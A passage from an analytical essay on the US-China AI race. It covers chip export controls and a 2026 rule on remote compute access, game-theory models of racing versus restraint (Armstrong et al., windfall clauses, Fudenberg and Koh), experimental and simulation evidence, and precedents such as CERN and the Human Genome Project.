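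The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022. A year later it changed the technical test for restricted chips and required licences for exports to more than 40 countries, to catch sellers who sent chips to China through a third country. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes both sets of rules.

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

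The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other countries. That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

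At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is a little under half of what the larger gpt-oss model took to train, and about 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for modest projects without triggering the rule, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model in one place. Dividing a run among connected sites wouldn't avoid the rule, because it counts linked data centres together.

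Suppliers also have to ask who a data centre's customers are, because if the centre won't say, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad. A centre that later switches them to a restricted use needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception.

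Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many they grant. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. This exemption may be hard to enforce because the same chips can often do both exempt and restricted work, which is also a problem for verifying a treaty.

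### Whether the controls work

The controls appear to have limited China's chips more than its models. An analysis cited by Anthropic found that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese models trail American ones by much less than that difference would lead one to expect. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from November 2025, estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

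Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to loopholes and distillation. If that's right, stopping both should widen the gap. Compute may also matter less than the company thinks, because ideas spread quickly and Chinese engineers have learned to use their chips well. Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips than American ones even if Washington allowed unrestricted sales, because they have less money to invest. Brookings blames China's shortage of compute partly on limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a tenth of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each planned to invest, on average, in 2026.

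Critics say export controls drove China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government was spending heavily on the industry years before the controls began, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. Both claims could be true, since China may have tried harder because of the controls and still not caught up.

The new rule should provide better evidence on whether compute controls can secure a long lead. Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence. If officials enforce the rule and, a year or two later, Chinese models are still only several months behind, that would be strong evidence that the controls cannot secure such a lead.

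### Is the lead long enough to use?

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But in November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of his second essay. Using the entire lead for safety work would therefore allow a year at most, so his plan works only if the lead grows first. Anthropic says that better chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so the plan depends heavily on the weak evidence about chips.

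No American company can rely on the country's lead over China if it slows down alone, because its domestic competitors are closer than its Chinese ones. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its advantage over OpenAI or Google. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

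Some writers think the United States could slow down more than many Americans believe without losing its lead. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to an American panic in the Cold War over a Soviet advantage in missiles that did not exist. Belfield names secrecy as one of the causes of that panic, so developing AI in secret could carry a similar risk. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules would cause too little delay to decide the race. The present lead is probably long enough for more thorough testing, but it might be much too short if researchers found that they couldn't control the next system.

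### Would seeking a lead provoke the race?

Chinese leaders may see an American lead as a threat, even if Washington sees it as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a 2025 report which warned that, if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before it was too late. He also asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since America could have the best model while China uses AI in more of its factories. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has chosen to focus on using AI and is willing to stay a year or two behind on models. If so, China is mostly not racing American companies to build the best model.

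American companies have also benefited from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used the idea for years to argue for military contracts and against regulation, and says it has damaged international cooperation. This is a reason to be careful with the companies' claims about the threat, though the threat may still be real.

Belfield replies that an alliance would frighten China less than a purely American project would. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments had to know about it, and the project could show China edited versions of its safety tests. Anthropic argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. So far the controls have caused friction without ending talks. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced its November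 rule. Two days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and in its account of the meeting China called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Who would hold the power?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the head of the leading company decide what to do about it, particularly when that company is preparing to go public. Amodei proposes involving outside evaluators and Congress. But a regulator strong enough to stop a model could also abuse that power. Freedom Bunker quotes a start-up founder who complains that Amodei says nothing about keeping the officials in check.

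*We could win the AI war*, a Fox News opinion piece that supports American leadership and welcomes the race with China, warns that the government could turn the same AI systems on its own citizens through many small decisions that officials make in the name of speed.

Belfield admits that his partnership might reduce about four frontier projects to one. He argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a project with several democratic governments would be harder to misuse than one with a single government. He would add oversight by Congress and the courts. These are fair arguments against a secret national project, but they are a weaker defence of his own, because the allies would have no vote. Their main protection would be the threat to withdraw their chipmaking equipment, energy and researchers. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could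 easily act on that threat while they rely on American forces for their defence.

### Would the leader share?

Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. As Belfield notes, the United States kept both countries out of its decisions and denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. An AI partnership could put its terms in writing, as the F-35 partners did, but its members would struggle to enforce them against a government that had AGI and didn't want to share it.

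Countries outside the alliance would have even less protection. Belfield discusses what they might receive mainly in a footnote. He says that fairness favours sharing, because everyone bears some of the risk, but that many international agreements are bargains, and that more research is needed on what poorer countries could offer in return. Anthropic's paper supports worldwide distribution of American AI, which would give many of these countries access as customers. Such access could do a lot of good, but these customers would have no more say in what the supplier builds than the Ugandan language team has at Alibaba.

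MacAskill's draft treaty reserves a share of the equity for outsiders in advance. Governments that want to lead could make a similar commitment now, while they still need other countries' chips, engineers and customers. They will probably need these much less once they have AGI.

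## Whether competition defeats cooperation

The case for a national lead assumes that a state that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that assumption makes racing sensible, though it can't predict what the US or Chinese government will do.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 6. A state that races alone gets 10, and the one it leaves behind gets 1. If both race, they get 5 each. Any race, by one state or both, also has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The numbers are invented, and each state's average payoff is then:

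| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 1 × (1 − *p*) |
| **Race** | 10 × (1 − *p*) | 5 × (1 − *p*) |

If its rival races, a state always does better by racing too, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way and 5 is better than 1. If its rival holds back, it does better by racing only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is above 6, which means *p* is below 0.4. Below that point the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get at most 5 when they could have had 6. A promise to hold back would not solve this, since each state would gain by breaking it even if it trusted the other completely. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example through inspections and penalties.

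When *p* is above 0.4, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint is stable and both states prefer it, but each has to trust the other enough to risk being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival holding back above 2(1 − *p*)/(3*p*). The trust required falls as the perceived danger rises, from 67% when *p* is 0.5 to 17% when *p* is 0.8.

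The threshold of 0.4 depends heavily on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. Payoffs of 0 for a catastrophe and 1 for being left behind describe a government that considers a rival's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as −100 instead, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once *p* passes about 3.6%. That is well below the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues think justifies stopping.

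Whether mutual restraint is stable also depends on whether one state racing alone is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer ran only half the risk because it could take more care, *p* would have to pass 0.8 before mutual restraint became stable. Two officials who agree about the danger of a full race could therefore disagree about whether a treaty can last.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject the argument. They think supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks of hurrying. They also argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. The table leaves out this effect because its two choices are simultaneous, whereas real governments watch each other for years.

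### How a close rival reduces safety

States and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes Bostrom's worry about close rivals in a model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

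Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*, since the leader's AI works with probability *s*. If it instead overtakes the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, it gets about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 20% chance of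 being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk of disaster over randomly drawn team capabilities. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is about 67% at enmity 1 and 42% at enmity 0.5. With five teams at enmity 1 it is 83%, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Merging teams therefore lowers the risk, which supports a joint project that reduces the number of racers but counts against one that adds another.

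These percentages assume that full safety precautions would slow a team by as much as the entire difference between the best possible team and the worst. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, skill would matter more and skipping precautions less, and the risk at enmity 1 would also be 42%. Nobody has measured where real AI development falls on this scale, so the percentages are not forecasts.

The most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. For two teams, their formulas give these risks:

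| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the cut probably won't decide the race but will make disaster more likely if the team wins. A team that knows a rival is just behind it can see that a small cut would decide the race. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones risk cutting safety in the hope of winning. At enmity 0.5, this is worse than full information, under which a team with a comfortable lead knows it can be careful and still win.

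Companies today publish benchmark scores and test each other's models, so they are probably closest to the right-hand column. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In this model, a small gap leaves little room for safety.

### Pledging the winnings

If enmity makes the race dangerous, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Unlike most ideas for easing competition, it could also pay directly for work on disease or poverty.

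*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Each company gives the donation a rating *d*, from 0 (as good as having the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The donated part is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so the companies have less to compete for, and their effective enmity falls from *e* to *e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.3, their effective enmity is about 0.59. A leader with a gap of 0.2 then raises its safety from 20% to 34%. If they pledge everything, the leader takes every precaution.

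Companies might sign such a clause out of self-interest. In the two-team race with a 67% risk, a company can expect only a sixth of the prize, since it wins half the time and the winner's AI works a third of the time. By Bova and colleagues' formula, it would do better to pledge the whole prize unless it considered the donation at least 83% as bad as a disaster. In the milder race they use as their main example, the threshold is about 40%. So the clause appeals most to companies in the most dangerous races. It would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no company would be bound before its competitors.

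Bova and colleagues also ask whether a company would regret signing the pledge after learning its position in the race. They conclude that it usually wouldn't, although a leader might want a smaller pledge. But a leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions anyway would only lose money by keeping its pledge, and that company is the most likely to win.

The greater difficulty is that the game ends when somebody wins, so it doesn't cover whether the winner then pays what it owes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt the courts that would enforce the clause. OpenAI gave up its early commitment to openness with far less money at stake. The same doubt applies to the equity that MacAskill would reserve for outside countries, though a treaty among several governments may be harder to escape than one company's pledge.

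### Developers who copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model in which simulated developers compete in pairs. Those who do badly tend to copy those who do well, rather than calculating their best move.

Each race takes a number of steps, each of which brings in some income, and ends with a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost at every step. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast, but at any step it may be found out and earn nothing for that step. It also has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

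In a short race, the cost of safety and the chance of being caught hardly matter compared with the prize. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*, so both would be better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour needs a higher *p* to spread, because unsafe developers beat every safe one they meet. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers do better only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

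Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only between the 33% and 78% thresholds, where developers would benefit if they all acted safely but drift toward acting unsafely. Above 78%, safe behavior spreads without regulation. Below 33%, they find that regulation would do harm by slowing progress that benefits everyone.

That last conclusion depends on whom Han and colleagues count as "everyone". They define welfare as the competitors' average payoff, so a 30% chance of ruin is acceptable if the gains from extra speed make up for it. This is a poor guide to AGI, where most of the people at risk would not be developers, though it might be reasonable for a company launching an ordinary product. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when competitors share the setback, but that version still excludes people outside the competition.

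In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize, so being caught can ruin an unsafe developer, and safe behaviour is more common. Whether a race is short or long depends partly on what developers believe. A company that expects AGI in two years has more reason to cut corners than one that expects it in twenty, even if both face the same risk.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom. Unsafe behaviour changed little when every developer had the same number of rivals, but became much rarer when a few developers had many connections and most had few, as in many real business networks. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole field through a few central companies. That may help within one country, but probably less between the United States and China, since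 neither is a small part of a large network.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common objection that a moratorium on superintelligence may be desirable but would go against each state's interest.

In one model, two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make their systems safe, with no risk. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a state more likely to win. What a state should do depends on four things: how far ahead one state is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the outcome is, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to the benefit of a safe victory and, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, can be a loss, not just the absence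 of a prize.

The following results come from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, assuming that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty. "One state ahead" means that one state's lead is slightly greater than the speed a rival gains by racing.

| Cost of catastrophe (benefit of winning = 1) | States level | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | Both race |
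| **2** | Either both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| **5** | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
| **10** | Both pause | Both pause |

When the states are level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a cost of about 1.6. From a cost of about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Greater uncertainty about who would win lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by cutting corners if luck may decide the race anyway. A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause easier.

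A clear national lead makes it easier for the leader to pause, as Anthropic and Amodei argue. But the right-hand column shows that when the harm from a catastrophe is moderate, the follower races because its rival has slowed down and it has a chance to catch up. A lead therefore gives the leader time but doesn't necessarily get the follower to cooperate.

Roussel and colleagues' model favors a pause by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Neither state gives up its chance of winning by pausing, and the model doesn't count the delay as a loss. Scher and colleagues expect that their moratorium could last decades. A leader who wants cures within a lifetime, or results before an election, would need a much stronger fear of catastrophe to accept that delay.

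The paper also claims that the fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are evidence of what researchers, the public and some officials think, but the calculation depends on what the leaders of two countries believe. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are reasons to examine the assumptions closely, though not to doubt the algebra.

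### Slowing down without a treaty

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper after Amodei's September call to pace frontier AI development. In their model, each company can observe the other and respond, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model each state chooses only once.

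At every moment, each of the two companies chooses how fast to develop its system, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the more capable of the two systems. Once that system exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits, and the risk rises as the gap widens. A company earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does.

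There are three possible results, depending on the level of danger:

- **Low.** Growth is worth more than the risk, so each company races whatever its rival does.
- **Intermediate.** Both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. If the companies start level, both may prefer the slower path, but one can't reach it alone.
- **High.** Permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a company facing a rival that never slows would gain by pausing briefly.

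Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the intermediate case. The leader starts slightly ahead, and its rival always races. The leader's expected profits are 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Slowing down loses it only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both could stay safe permanently.

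Faster safety research and greater patience both make slowing down easier to sustain. The faster safety improves, the less a company gives up by keeping pace with it. In the paper's examples, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes restraint possible at a fifth of the danger previously required. Governments could therefore help by paying for safety research, even without signing a treaty.

Governments would find two features of this restraint hard to accept. First, the leading company waits while the company behind races to catch up, so the leader loses its lead by cooperating. Amodei instead wants democracies to slow down by using only part of their lead. Second, a leader may refuse to slow down if its system is already far beyond what safety research can handle, because the wait would be too long and dangerous. By this reasoning, an agreement made early is easier to keep than one made in a crisis,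 but MacAskill offers his plan mainly for a crisis.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider hidden progress. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may discover cheating only after a delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains three months' worth of full-speed work. In the intermediate case, mutual restraint fails once the delay is too long. They suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay, which supports Anthropic's commitment to admit them.

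This seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous. But teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so if they learn that a rival is close, they can respond only by cutting safety to stay ahead, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same knowledge to punish cheating. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

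The model also makes the optimistic assumptions that both companies know exactly how far safety research has come and how the risk grows beyond it, and that the research continues even if nobody pays for it. Its assumption that the companies care about a disaster only as a loss of profits is pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they don't test this.

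### What people do when they play

People in experiments don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a version of Han's race for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

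Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference, and many players chose the unsafe option even at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The opponent's behavior did seem to matter. In the later analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful than those who were behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The evidence that people imitate an unsafe rival is stronger than the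 evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

If leaders behave similarly, stronger warnings about the size of the risk might have less effect than visible restraint by the other side. However, the players risked only their own payoffs, had nobody to consult, and had no way to sign an agreement.

In experiments published from 2012 onward, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how groups respond to a shared danger, with climate change in mind. Group members could contribute money, and all of them would suffer a loss if their total fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation usually collapsed when they knew only the range it fell in. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had much less effect.

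A known threshold creates an assurance game, because a member who holds back money may cause the loss everyone wants to avoid. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, each contribution reduces the danger only slightly, and members are tempted to let others pay. The thousandfold range in proposed limits on training compute suggests that AI is more like the second case. Research that narrowed this range might do more to bring about an agreement than further arguments about how bad a catastrophe would be.

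Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but include more of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside specialist interviewed the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

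Races usually developed. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. They tended to side with their own governments, and several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. The losing bloc then often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and American chip controls seem to have had roughly the same effect.

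Players made agreements, usually when governments imposed them, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain. Even so, good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states. In terms of the earlier models, the guarantee reduces enmity, because a state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent that success.

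Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on facilitators' memories, so they can't say how often each outcome occurred or what caused it. The game's designers also built it to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The fact that players raced is therefore weak evidence that governments would. The games are more useful for finding ways a promising agreement might fail.

### From players to governments

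The claim that competition must defeat cooperation depends on particular conditions, such as a low risk of catastrophe or a rival's victory being nearly as bad as a catastrophe. If those conditions don't hold, restraint can be in each state's interest, though states may still fail to cooperate.

Nobody can observe the numbers that decide between these cases. Governments cannot measure enmity, and experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Depending on which reasonable values a modeller chooses, racing can look inevitable or a pause can look like the obvious choice. The models predict the direction of effects more reliably than their size. Several suggest that less hostility, fewer close rivals and faster detection of cheating would help, though the effect of information varies.

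A state is also made up of players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years, so a policy that is good for the country over decades may be bad for the party in power. In Intelligence Rising, American elections often disrupted long-term plans. Companies can also lobby a government to race even if a pause would serve the country better.

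Most of these models leave out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could both believe they were winning and both be willing to fight. A state that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack while it still could. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the runner-up can only cut safety or accept defeat, but a real runner-up with nuclear weapons could also go to war.

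*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a model from the study of war to this problem. In the original model, a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged. In the adapted version, the leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate a weaker state's sovereignty, and the weaker state has to decide whether to attack before it knows if that is true. A promise alone is unlikely to convince the weaker state, because a leader that planned to dominate would make the same promise. To be believable, a signal has to harm a would-be conqueror's interests more than a peaceful leader's. Giving the rival some ability to shut down the leader's data centres might qualify, much as MacAskill would give his project's founders kill switches.

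The models also assume that each side knows what game the other is playing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which fits the view that it cares more about using AI widely than about having the best model. If they are right, an American government that races because it expects China to do so would be responding to a choice China hasn't made, and might give China a reason to race.

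## What joint scientific and commercial projects achieved

Earlier joint projects offer some evidence on whether governments would keep a joint AGI project going once it became expensive or their relations soured, which game theory can't settle. CERN is one of the models people suggest most often for one, and MacAskill based his plan on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Two other projects resemble AI in ways that CERN doesn't. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, had to race a private company, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has rival powers among its members.

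### CERN

Twelve European states agreed on CERN's founding treaty in the early 1950s. They wanted machines that few of them could afford alone, and they wanted "to bring nations and people together for the peaceful pursuit of science", as CERN put it in 2022. Each member pays according to its national income (CERN, *The convention is complete*). Germany pays the most, 21% of an annual budget of about 1.4 billion Swiss francs (Womersley, 2024, *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project*), but has one vote, like every other member.

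CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. These rules make joining easier because a state doesn't have to worry that another member will turn the research into a weapon or keep the results to itself.

CERN's best-known discovery is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted decades earlier. The World Wide Web also began there, as a way for scientists to share documents, and CERN gave the software away. The web has affected far more people than the Higgs boson has, but CERN's members hadn't set out to build it and couldn't control how people used it.

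CERN also works slowly. In May 2026 its council adopted a new collider as its next flagship project. According to *FCC Week Summary* (Guimarães da Costa, 2026), physics communities in 24 of the 25 member states support it, private donors have promised €860 million, and the draft EU budget for 2028–2034 contains another €3 billion. But the project costs several billion francs more than CERN's own budget can cover, and many members are spending more on defence. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* reports that CERN has until 2028 to find the money and decide whether to build the collider, which might start collecting data around 2045. Physicists can wait that long, partly because China did not consider a competing collider for its 2026–2030 plan, according to Physics World, but AI developers whose leads last only months could not work at this pace.

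CERN was also meant to bring nations together, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested that purpose. Soviet and then Russian institutes had worked with CERN under formal agreements since 1967, and one of its detectors contains brass from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings. Two weeks after the invasion, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. It later announced that it would let the cooperation agreement expire in November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

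About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 90 found jobs with European or American institutions and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment, which is not much for an organisation of its size.

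CERN made one exception, for its agreement with an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. Critics want to end this agreement too because nearly 80% of the laboratory's budget comes from Russia and it works with at least 78 institutes under sanctions. Defenders reply that the agreement keeps a channel of communication open. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and later Russia, supports the break and expects relationships to resume after the war.

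Cooperation in physics did not visibly help prevent the war in Ukraine, though it had survived most of the Cold War. Russia was never a member of CERN, so the council only had to decline to renew an agreement. CERN's experience is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if a full member became an enemy.

### The Human Genome Project

American government agencies and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of the Human Genome Project, and laboratories in several other countries did part of the work. Scientists and funders made the project's rules without a treaty or a system of national votes, and the rules were quite effective.

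The most important rule dates from 1996, when the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post their data on an open website within 24 hours of sequencing it. American policy had previously allowed six months. The laboratory heads wanted to encourage research, and perhaps also to discourage patents on genes. According to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010), laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

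The publicly funded Human Genome Project started in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that aimed to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project's leaders soon moved their deadline up to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft before completing a nearly perfect sequence. Many observers credit Celera's entry for the change. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project finished in April 2003.

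Competition sped up the public genome project but also led it to accept a lower standard for a while. That did little harm, because scientists could correct the draft genome later. People who worry about AI races doubt that developers would get a similar chance to correct a superintelligence.

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera sold access to the genes only it had sequenced. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes within two years.

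### What Celera's temporary ownership cost

The economist Heidi Williams used this episode to measure whether ownership of a discovery holds back later work. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were covered by Celera's terms for some time. She counted the scientific papers published about each gene and checked whether researchers had linked it to a trait or disease and whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on it.

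By 2009, an average Celera gene had 1.2 papers, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and 3.0% of Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But these differences could be misleading. Part of the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes early, such as the one involved in Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

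- **Adjusting for earlier interest.** She took account of how many papers scientists had published about each gene before 2001. The difference in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the difference in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.
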